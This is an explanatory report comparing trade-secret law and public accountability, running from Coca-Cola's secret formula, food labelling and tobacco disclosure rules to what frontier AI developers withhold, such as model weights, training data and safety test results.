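# Trade secrets and public accountability: from secret recipes to frontier AI

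## What is a trade secret, and what is public accountability?

A trade secret is information that a business keeps from its competitors and that has value because they lack it. The standard example is a cola recipe, and few people feel wronged because they can't read it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also keep trade secrets. When the secret is how a company trained or tested a model that hundreds of millions of people use, many more people think the company owes them an explanation. In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) describes this conflict as an old one. A company has good reason to hide a recipe or production method from competitors, and its customers have good reason to ask about the nature and risks of what they consume. Sometimes the information customers want is the same information the company wants to hide. The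 law then has to favor one side, and Hattingh grants that the choice can be as much political as legal.

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. A developer trains it by having computers adjust the numbers, using huge quantities of text, images and computer code, until the model predicts that material well. Further training shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though each law that uses the term sets its own threshold. Most people use these models over the internet by typing a request and getting a reply. The file itself usually stays on servers the developer controls, where users cannot examine it the way a laboratory can test a bottle of cola.

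### The three conditions

Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions: people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out; it has commercial value for that reason; and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The American version of this definition is in *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a section of the United States Code that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended. The European Union's version is in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, finds the same three elements, almost word for word, in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

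Secrecy here depends on what people in the business know. A company may tell its employees, suppliers and lawyers, and the information stays secret as long as the trade at large does not have it. The American definition used to refer to what "the public" did not know, but in 2016 Congress replaced "the public" with a reference to other persons who could obtain economic value from the information. A combination can also qualify when none of its parts would. Dubey's examples are a customer database assembled from public sources and a process that puts known steps in an undisclosed order.

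American scholars read the condition about value as tying the law to competition. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, went through the federal statute's long list of examples, such as formulas, designs, processes and program code, and found nothing resembling workplace injuries, accidents or violations of law. They think it would be "more than a stretch" to include such things. The European text gives companies a stronger basis for claiming secrecy. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, treats information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, and bad news about a product can do that. Whether this makes a damaging test result a trade secret is arguable.

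This report distinguishes between know-how and safety data. Know-how is company information that would let a rival copy a product or process. Safety data is information about what a product does to people or the world, such as test results, known hazards and incidents. A recipe is know-how, and a finding that one of its ingredients is toxic is safety data. Hattingh observes that a company can more easily claim secrecy for specific "nuts and bolts" information than for a general description, because a rival can copy from the specifics. The two kinds can overlap, since a detailed enough test report may reveal how the product works.

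A company must also take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, such as having staff sign confidentiality agreements, restricting access to files, or splitting a process between teams so that few people see the whole. Dubey reports that national courts in Europe disagree about how much effort to require. The directive excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills that employees learn on the job, which they may take to a competitor.

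### What the law forbids

Trade secret law forbids certain ways of obtaining a secret, but it does not give the owner exclusive rights to the idea. Under the American definitions, these "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and the breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It is also unlawful to use or reveal a secret known to have been obtained this way. The United States Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for stealing a secret to benefit a foreign government. The next section sets a maximum of 10 years for ordinary commercial theft.

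American and European law also allow people to learn a trade secret through independent discovery or reverse engineering. A chemist who discovers the cola formula independently may use it. Reverse engineering is working out how a product was made by studying it, so a competitor may buy a bottle, analyse the contents and sell a copy, although in Europe a contract can sometimes rule this out. The owner can therefore stop little beyond particular wrongs, and *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022) concludes that a trade secret gives its owner substantially less than an exclusive right against everyone.

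That limit matters less when outsiders have no direct access to the product. Kapczynski cites the legal scholar Jeanne Fromer, who argues that trends in computing have strengthened trade secrecy by making reverse engineering and independent discovery technically harder. A model that runs on its developer's servers fits that description fairly well, because outsiders can question it and study its answers but cannot inspect the model itself.

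A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. In return, the inventor gets the right to stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited term, generally twenty years from the date of application. The right holds even against someone who invents the same thing independently. When the term ends, anyone may use the published description. No office examines or registers a trade secret, and protection lasts for as long as the information stays secret.

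Inventors may choose trade secrecy over a patent even though it gives them a weaker right. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, points out that secrecy is cheaper and quicker to obtain because it needs no government approval. It also covers things no patent office would accept, such as customer lists and marketing plans. The public benefits less from secrecy than from a patent, because it may never see the information and no official has checked that the information deserves protection.

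### A right against rivals

According to Graves and Katyal, most trade secret disputes since the nineteenth century have involved a company suing either an employee who left for a competitor or a former business partner who kept using what the company had shared. Neither kind of dispute involves a regulator. The right to stop a rival from using a stolen recipe does not give a company the right to withhold that recipe from a government, or from the public where a law requires publication.

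American and European laws both keep these matters separate. Under the United States Code, trade secret law does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity", and it protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The European Union's directive goes further. It does not affect rules that require companies to disclose information, "including trade secrets", to the public or the authorities in the public interest, or rules that let authorities publish what companies have submitted to them. Under the directive, courts must also dismiss a claim against someone who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

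Trade secret law creates no duty to disclose anything. Unless another law requires disclosure, a company may withhold information whether or not it is a trade secret. Other laws can restrict disclosure. Kapczynski notes that a separate American statute, the Trade Secrets Act, may bar federal officials from releasing genuine trade secrets they hold, and that companies now invoke the constitutional protection of property to challenge disclosure laws.

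The argument from property depends partly on what kind of thing a trade secret is, which governments have never agreed on. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) recounts that the United States tried and failed to have trade secrets recognised as property during the TRIPS negotiations. The treaty refers only to "undisclosed information", which it places under the rules against unfair competition. American law nonetheless treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while the European directive expressly creates no exclusive right. Kapczynski thinks the older view was better. She argues that a legislature may require companies to disclose information as a condition of selling in its market whenever that information helps to show what a product is, though she acknowledges that later court decisions and much official practice go against her.

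The line has become even less clear in practice. In 2020 the US Treasury at first refused to name the businesses that had received emergency pandemic loans, saying the names were "proprietary information". After protests from Congress and the press, it agreed within days to name those with loans above $150,000. Graves and Katyal collect similar claims, including those of companies that called their worker-injury figures confidential when journalists asked for them. Kapczynski adds that Google claimed the water and energy needs of a North Carolina data center as trade secrets.

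Critics picked these examples to make a case, and they do not show how common such claims are, but the weakness they illustrate is real. Because no office examines trade secrets, the company defines its own, and that definition stands until somebody pays for a lawsuit. The challenger then has to dispute what is secret and valuable inside the company when only the company can open its files, so a weak claim can hold for years.

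### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens traces the idea to bookkeeping in 1085, when William I of England required his landholders to give a count of what they possessed. The direction has since reversed, and the powerful now have to account for their own conduct.

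Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a penalty separates being held to account from merely handing over information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot impose fines may still get a wrong put right, and because having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is itself unpleasant.

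Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. A company that voluntarily posts a safety report on its website may tell readers a good deal, but it had no obligation to write the report, can ignore readers' questions, and may drop the practice next year. Bovens considers openness an important prerequisite for accountability, because a forum needs information to work with, but not accountability itself.

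Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so applying the idea to companies takes some care. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated power to the minister, but nobody delegated power to a soft-drink maker or an AI developer. Bovens allows for forums that delegated nothing, such as courts, so accountability can exist without delegation, but the duty to answer must then have another source. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds a reason for it in companies' use of algorithms that affect who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and that are hard to scrutinize when they are proprietary. She doubted that legislators would act, so she looked to codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. A code of conduct on its own is weak by Bovens's test, because the company that wrote it is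 also the only one judging compliance.

### Four audiences

Different forums need different information. A regulator may need the full formula of a product, while a shopper needs to know whether it contains peanuts. Information can go to the public, to a regulator, to an outside evaluator who has promised confidentiality, or to a court. Because secrecy is relative, a trade secret can survive disclosure to all of these except the public.

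Once a trade secret is published and competitors can read it, it is no longer a secret, and no later ruling can restore it. But anyone can then examine the information, including people no official would have thought to ask. Hattingh argues that some risks come to light only in this way, as when someone recognises a listed ingredient as toxic years after the company published the list. A company can also redact a document, which means removing some passages before publishing it, but readers then have to trust whoever chose what to remove.

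Confidential disclosure means giving information to a regulator, a court or an outside evaluator who may not publish it freely. Regulators are the most familiar recipients, and unlike the public, they can usually demand more documents, order changes or impose fines. European law treats the disclosure as lawful where a statute requires it, and officials remain bound by their own duty of confidentiality. But the public has to trust what the regulator says. Kapczynski doubts that this is enough where regulators are weak, and she points out that citizens need some of the same information to judge the regulator. She has a stake in the question because she joined a lawsuit for drug-trial data held by the US Food and Drug Administration, but her argument does not depend on her involvement.

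An outside evaluator resembles a financial auditor, who reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion on them. The evaluator promises to keep the company's secrets and reports a conclusion. The value of that conclusion depends on who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator saw, and whether the company could block the report. Evaluators usually can't compel a company to do anything. Bovens writes that public auditors expose waste and suggest improvements, then rely on parliament to apply the pressure.

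A court can order a company to produce documents and rule on what they contain while keeping trade secrets confidential. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the European directive lets judges limit who sees the documents, close the hearing to outsiders and publish a redacted judgment, but at least one person from each side and the lawyers must have full access. Everyone who takes part must keep the information confidential even after the case ends, unless the court finally decides that it was never a trade secret or it becomes generally known in the trade.

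## Why may a recipe stay secret, and where does that right stop?

Coca-Cola's formula is secret, but much of what goes into the drink is public. American food law requires a manufacturer to list ingredients on the label in descending order of weight. The label on an American can of Coke lists carbonated water, high-fructose corn syrup, caramel color, phosphoric acid, natural flavors and caffeine. A separate panel gives the calories and the sugar, 39 grams in a 12-ounce can. The company does not have to explain how it mixes the ingredients or give the quantities of most of them, and the part it guards most closely appears only as "natural flavors".

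"Natural flavor" on a food label may stand for one oil or for dozens of compounds, because federal law lets a company list flavorings as a group without naming each one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a natural flavor as an oil, extract, distillate or similar product that comes from a plant or animal source, such as fruit, bark, roots, meat or milk, and that serves mainly to add taste rather than nutrition.

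A chemist can find out some of what the label omits. Gas chromatography separates the volatile compounds in a sample, and mass spectrometry helps identify them, so a laboratory can tell which aroma compounds a cola contains and roughly how much of each. Working back from the compounds to the recipe is harder, because the same compound can come from several oils. This hinders a rival who wants to copy the drink much more than it hinders a toxicologist, who can test for lead or a banned additive without knowing how the company blended its flavorings.

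### India and the bottlers

The secret part of Coca-Cola's formula is a blend of flavoring oils and other ingredients called Merchandise 7X. In *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co.* (1985), Murray Schwartz, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Delaware, described how the company protected it. Only two people in the company knew the formula at any time, and they were not allowed to fly on the same airplane. The company kept the only written copy in an Atlanta bank vault that could be opened only by a resolution of the board. Schwartz thought marketing had created some of the mystique, but he had no doubt that the company owned a valuable secret.

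The company's general counsel, Robert Keller, gave the court an example of that value. He swore that Coca-Cola had given up India, a potential market of 550 million people, because the Indian government demanded the formula as a condition of doing business there. His affidavit was meant to protect the formula, and Schwartz mentions no other reason for the withdrawal. But India also required foreign companies to reduce their stake in Indian businesses to 40%, and Coca-Cola did not want to give up control. It left in 1977, and Indian manufacturers, one of them state-owned, replaced its drink with colas of their own. Coca-Cola returned in 1993. The dispute concerned ownership and the transfer of technology, not whether the drink was safe, so it offers little guidance on how a company should respond to a safety regulator.

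The bottlers in the Delaware case also had a commercial reason for wanting the formulas. They bought syrup from Coca-Cola under long-standing contracts, added carbonated water and sold the result. When the company introduced diet Coke in 1982, it said the drink was a new product outside those contracts and that it could set a new price for the syrup. The bottlers replied that diet Coke was a version of Coke and asked for the formulas to prove it.

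Schwartz applied a test that American courts use whenever one side in a lawsuit wants the other's trade secrets. The owner must first show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure might cause harm. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and that it needs the information to prepare its case. Finally, the judge weighs that need against the harm, counting only the harm that would follow from disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. This makes the last step hard for the owner to win, and Schwartz found that courts "virtually always" ordered disclosure once a party had shown relevance and need.

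The judge ordered Coca-Cola to produce the complete formulas for old Coke, new Coke, diet Coke, caffeine-free Coke and certain experimental diet colas. He suggested limiting access to the bottlers' trial lawyers and independent experts. The bottlers were unlikely to leak a recipe they made their living from. He refused their request for the formula of TAB, an older diet cola, because it would not help settle the dispute. He also ordered the company to hand over the results of some taste tests, and could not see how such results were trade secrets.

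Instead of disclosing the formulas, Coca-Cola had offered to agree, for the purposes of the case, that the secret ingredients in old Coke, new Coke and diet Coke were identical. The two sides had earlier used a similar agreement about Coke and diet Coke, but the bottlers no longer accepted it, partly because it was untrue. Schwartz rejected the offer because the bottlers' lawyers could not properly question the company's witnesses without the real formulas, which might also help the bottlers more than the agreed statement would.

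The company still refused, telling the court by letter that it would not produce the formulas, according to Quimbee's *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. v. Coca-Cola Co.*, a summary of a follow-up ruling in 1986. A federal judge can respond by treating disputed facts as proved against the company, excluding its evidence or even entering judgment for the other side. A company can therefore keep a secret that a judge has ordered it to reveal, if it is prepared to risk losing the case. This dispute was about the price of syrup, but the same choice would look much worse if a customer needed the formula to find out what had made them ill.

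### Why people tolerate the secret

Few people object to the secret recipe, because the secrecy does them little harm. Someone who distrusts Coca-Cola can drink something else, and nobody has to consume it because other people buy it. If a batch is contaminated, the harm falls mainly on the people who drank it, and the company can recall the rest. The best-known long-term risk comes from the sugar, and the amount is on the label. Outside laboratories can buy the drink and test it without permission. Anyone it injures can sue, and in most American states they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

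These protections vary in strength. Choice does little for a buyer who doesn't know about a hazard. Lawsuits come after the injury and work badly when an illness takes decades to appear or has many possible causes. Independent testing is probably the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on the company's honesty, although laboratories are better at finding known poisons than at recognizing new ones.

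Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers cannot accurately judge their quality even after using them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that markets for such goods reward the wrong things. They cite nutrition labels and the approval of medicines before sale as examples of rules that address this problem. A cola drinker can judge the taste without help but needs the label to judge the sugar content. Food law lets the company hide much of what produces the taste but makes it disclose the sugar content.

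### Does secrecy pay for invention?

Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that it encourages research, because a business will spend less on developing a product if its competitors can copy the result for free. Economists have tested this claim by studying what happened when American states strengthened their trade secret laws.

From 1981 onward, US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, at different times, and it strengthened protection more in some states than in others. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of the legal protection in each state and used it to study research and development spending by American businesses between 1979 and 1998. The act was associated with higher spending among larger companies and high-technology companies. The associated increase was 3.2% for the average company in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% for the average company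 in computers and office equipment. Png found no significant change in industrial machinery or in soaps and cleaners.

These results support the incentive argument, but the effect is modest and varies by industry. The stronger law made no measurable difference for soaps and cleaners, which are the closest of the four industries to soft drinks because they are cheap mixtures that companies sell largely on their brands. A frontier AI developer could more plausibly cite the figures for computers and medicines. But the data end in 1998 and measure research spending rather than useful inventions.

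Stronger secrecy also had drawbacks. In a companion study, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that the act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year. He used states' adoption of three other uniform laws as a statistical check, in case the states that adopted the act already differed in their patenting. Patents make inventions public, so companies may have been hiding work they would otherwise have disclosed. Wang (2023) found that companies benefited 27% to 51% less from other companies' research in related fields when those other companies were in states that had adopted the act. Fewer inventors also moved from companies in those states, which suggests that employees changing jobs would otherwise have spread some of the missing knowledge.

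Some states went further and let an employer restrict an inventor's move to a competitor if the new job would "inevitably" lead the inventor to reveal secrets. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay) compared inventors in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere and concluded that it damaged innovation. It measured innovation through patents, an imperfect measure because a company with stronger secrecy has less reason to apply for them. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) modeled how later inventions build on earlier ones. In the model, stronger secrecy encourages the initial research but can reduce later inventions so much that society ends up worse off.

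The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave companies another way to sue. *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (Hussinger, 2026) examined whether 7,590 publicly listed American companies mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports from 2011 to 2023. After the act, mentions increased more in industries that had already relied on secrecy. The number of companies declaring trade secrets for the first time rose most sharply in research-intensive manufacturing. The study shows that more companies claimed to have secrets, but not whether they invented more.

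All these studies compare stronger and weaker protection against rivals and departing employees. None tests what happens when a law makes companies disclose a product's hazards. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the case against theft is irrelevant to mandatory disclosure, and American and European statutes already treat the two separately. The remaining worry is that competitors would free-ride, using published information to profit from research they had not paid for.

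Cofone and Strandburg take that worry seriously, but they think it justifies secrecy only where disclosure would stop a company from recovering its investment. A company can often recover it in other ways, such as by patenting its invention or reaching the market first. They write about software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, but their reasoning also applies to recipes. Publishing the exact composition of 7X would help competitors copy it. Publishing a finding that one of its oils damaged the liver would not help them make a better cola, and might keep them from using the same oil. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger for know-how than for safety data.

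### Allergens

Food law makes companies reveal part of a secret recipe when a small amount of an ingredient could kill someone. The Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004 required American manufacturers to declare eight major allergens: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat and soybeans. Congress added sesame in 2021. Manufacturers must declare an allergen even when it is part of a flavoring whose ingredients the label need not otherwise list.

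A soft-drink maker whose secret flavoring contained milk protein would have to print "milk" on the label, but could keep the quantity and the rest of the formula secret. That disclosure gives people with a milk allergy the information they need and reveals almost nothing useful to a rival. Outside testing does not protect people with the allergy, because they cannot send each new product to a laboratory before tasting it.

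This solution works only for hazards that lawmakers have listed. European law, for example, requires companies to declare celery and mustard, which are not on the American list. An American with a mustard allergy may have to ask the manufacturer what "natural flavors" or "spices" means, and the manufacturer may decline to answer.

### Additives that companies declare safe

The FDA can also lack information about ingredients. When Congress required government approval for new food additives in 1958, it exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognized as safe (GRAS). According to *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, people originally understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour. But companies could decide for themselves that a new substance qualified. *What additives are in your food?* (PBS News, 2026) reports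 that for nearly 70 years they have been able to add such substances to food without informing the FDA.

The FDA runs a voluntary scheme in which a company submits its safety evidence in a notice, which the agency publishes. By March 2025 the FDA had filed more than 1,200 of these notices for human food. But Holland & Knight also report that, as of 2011, at least 1,000 substances had entered the food supply without one, and the public had not seen the safety evidence behind them. The legal standard is general recognition of safety among experts, and experts cannot generally recognize a substance as safe if the company keeps the evidence secret.

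Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists several cases in which the FDA learned of potentially unsafe or unlawful uses of ingredients only after products were on sale or people had reported harm. The cases include caffeinated alcoholic drinks and tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. In 2022, hundreds of people reported illness after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour. Outsiders could have tested the dish, but they had no particular reason to suspect the flour until people became ill.

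On August 10, 2026, HHS, the federal health department that includes the FDA, announced a proposal to make notification compulsory. The proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), is open for public comment until December 9, 2026, and notification stays voluntary unless the FDA issues a final version. New substances would generally need a full notice. For substances already on the market, companies could submit a shorter form giving the name, the foods that contain the substance, the amounts and the purpose. The FDA would publish a list of these forms, but companies would not have to include the underlying safety data in them.

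Under the reform, regulators would learn much more about what people are eating, but they would not gain control over what enters the market. Companies could still sell a substance before and during the FDA's review. Covington notes that the FDA does not claim that failure to notify would in itself make a food illegal. The agency would treat the failure as one reason to examine the substance sooner. Companies would have 18 months after the rule took effect before full notices became compulsory. At a webinar in October, FDA officials defended the plan as a way to give the agency and the public a clearer picture while preserving the exemption from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has asked Congress for stronger powers.

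The proposal also affects the secret part of a soft drink. The flavor industry's trade association set up a panel that has judged many flavoring substances safe. Covington points out that the panel's approval would not exempt a substance from notification unless the FDA had also reviewed it. The FDA could then learn which compounds companies use as flavorings without learning how any one company combines them.

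### Cigarettes

Cigarette makers kept their recipes secret too, and for decades the law helped them. In 1984, Congress first required them to give the health department a yearly list of their additives, but the list did not have to identify companies, brands or quantities, and officials had to keep it confidential. The public did not see a combined list until 1994, the year of the congressional tobacco hearings, when the major companies released the names of 599 additives. Massachusetts later tried to publish ingredients brand by brand, but lost in Philip Morris v. Reilly.

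Many of the additives on the 1994 list, such as cocoa, licorice and sugar, were familiar from food, but an ingredient that is safe to eat may produce something harmful when burned and inhaled. The tobacco itself also produces poisons when it burns. A complete recipe would still have left out the information that mattered most to smokers: what the smoke contained and what it did to them.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires manufacturers to give the FDA a list of the ingredients in each brand, with quantities, including what they add to the paper and filter. They must also report nicotine content and hand over research on health effects. The FDA must protect trade secrets in these submissions, but it must also publish the quantities of harmful substances in each brand, in a form that does not mislead ordinary readers. In 2012 the agency identified 93 harmful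 or potentially harmful substances in tobacco products and smoke.

Almost none of the reasons for tolerating Coca-Cola's secret applied to cigarettes. Addiction weakened the smoker's choice, and the smoke also harmed nonsmokers. Competing brands carried the same basic danger. Outsiders could test cigarettes, but the standard smoking machines made "light" brands look safer than they were, because smokers inhaled more deeply than the machines did or covered the ventilation holes. Smokers could sue, but for about four decades they won almost nothing in American courts.

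### What the recipe analogy supports

The cola example supports letting a company keep know-how from its competitors, and from the public, when people can avoid the product and outsiders can check it for danger. It does not support a right to keep know-how from everyone, since a court ordered Coca-Cola to reveal its formula in a dispute that was only about money. It also does not justify withholding safety data. People accept the secrecy of 7X because they believe it hides a flavor, and they would probably stop accepting it if they learned that it hid a toxic ingredient.

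A company that compares its product to a cola with a secret recipe therefore has to show that the product shares the features that make the cola's secret tolerable. Cigarettes looked like an ordinary consumer product with a private blend, but the comparison would have misled people who relied on it. An AI developer would need to show that people can avoid its model's effects, that any harm would stay limited, and that outsiders can find dangerous behavior without seeing the developer's internal records.

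## What do frontier AI companies keep secret, and why?

Coca-Cola is famous for one secret, but a frontier AI developer has many, ranging from huge files to short ideas. The most valuable file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. A training method may be much shorter. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

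Trade secret law can cover much more than weights and methods. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, adds training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work, which would save a rival from repeating failed experiments. He thinks even a company's pursuit of a particular capability could qualify, if the company keeps it secret and competitors would gain from knowing about it.

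An item that a rival would pay millions for may be of little use to someone judging the model's risks, and the reverse is also true. Rough estimates for the main items are:

| Item | Worth to a rival | Worth to an attacker | Worth to someone judging the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high: a working copy without the cost of training | Very high: a model to run with its safeguards removed | High for specialists who can study the model's internals, low for everyone else |
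| Training methods | Very high: a cheaper route to an equally good model | High for a government or group that can train its own model, low for others | Moderate: clues to why the model behaves as it does |
| Training data | High: good data is costly to collect and license | Usually low, unless it contains private or hazardous material | High: signs of bias, dangerous content or leaked test questions |
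| Computing power used | Moderate: a guide to costs and plans | Low | Moderate: a rough guide to capability and environmental impact |
| Test results | Low to moderate: a competitor's weak points and testing methods | Low in summary, high if they include working instructions | Very high |
| Incidents | Low | High until the company fixes the weakness | Very high |
| Models used only inside the company | High: advance notice of what is possible | High if stolen | Very high: outsiders cannot test them |

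Test results and incident records are mostly safety data, while weights and training methods are mostly know-how. Training data is harder to classify. A list of sources would help a rival assemble the same data, but it would also help outsiders check whether the model was trained on private records or hazardous material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged in court a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

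Testing methods can also be both commercially sensitive and necessary for judging a developer's safety work. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy as soon as it learned the basic idea. The developer might then black out the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. A person who knew about past dealings between AI companies and their evaluators described the same overlap in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, and said it can lead to arguments and redactions.

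The public knows least about what happens inside the companies. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarizes a Stanford University report. Such databases depend on somebody making an incident public, so they can easily miss a failure during an internal test. A developer may also use a model for its own work long before outsiders can buy it and test it. California now requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use.

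### From open publication to GPT-4

AI research developed in universities, where scientists published their methods, and companies did the same for years. In 2017 Google researchers published the network design that most language models, including those of Google's competitors, now use. OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, promised to encourage its researchers to share "papers, blog posts, or code", according to Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. In 2019 it held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later. In 2020 it published the size of GPT-3 and the mix of its training data, but kept the weights secret and sold access to the model.

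OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld much more. Its 98 pages describe the model's exam results, its limitations and some of its risks, but not its size or architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One graph shows how performance improved with computing power, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4's total equals 1, which hides how much the company used.

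Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was secretive about GPT-4 mainly because it did not want competitors to replicate the model quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*).

Researchers objected that they could no longer check OpenAI's work. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic, said that without the training data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which biases the model had picked up or decide where people should not use it. Sasha Luccioni, a scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. OpenAI did promise to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition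 and safety against the scientific value of openness, but the disclosure would have been confidential and OpenAI would have chosen who received it.

Frontier AI companies now normally keep their models' weights secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index had closed weights and the next four had open weights. Developers that release weights still withhold other information. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

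### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what these companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish annually. Foundation models, which include frontier models and many smaller ones, are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. The index's latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 on the model itself, including its risks; and 36 on its use after release.

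Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. Of the 34 points available for this, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results on ability help to sell a model, while results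 on risk could expose the company to lawsuits.

Lawsuits may also explain some of the silence about training data. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to hide their sources that is separate from competition or public safety. Wan and colleagues think companies keep quiet about computing power because they see their huge investments in it as a competitive advantage. But they attribute most of the variation in disclosure to each company's own choices, because IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model and Midjourney earned none. IBM had less to lose than a frontier developer, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million. Its score shows that a company can disclose this much, but it is weak evidence of how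 much the same disclosure would hurt OpenAI.

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell. The fall probably overstates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers made the test stricter in 2025, writing 55 new indicators and keeping only nine unchanged. But some of the decline was real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% submitted reports for the 2024 edition but only 30% did for 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

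Each indicator counts for one point, so disclosing water use earns as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. A company can therefore score high without publishing what someone worried about catastrophic risk would most want to know. The scores describe flagship models as of May 2025, before new disclosure rules in California and the European Union could have had much effect.

### When publication is itself dangerous

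AI developers have a reason for secrecy that Coca-Cola does not, because publishing some of their secrets could put people in danger. If Coca-Cola published its formula, the worst likely result would be more companies selling the same drink.

Model weights are the clearest example of something companies keep secret for security. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and the developer can't get the copy back. But some companies release their weights deliberately. If a thief could download a similar model for free, the security argument for secrecy applies only to what the stolen model does better.

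Test results can also be hazardous. Developers test whether a model could help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. The conclusion is safety data that the public can use, but a transcript of the model's most helpful answers might help a reader make such a weapon. A developer can publish the conclusion and the general method without the answers.

A model may also find a flaw in widely used software. Publishing the flaw before the software's maker has fixed it would help criminals more than users. Security researchers normally tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish, so this kind of secrecy is temporary.

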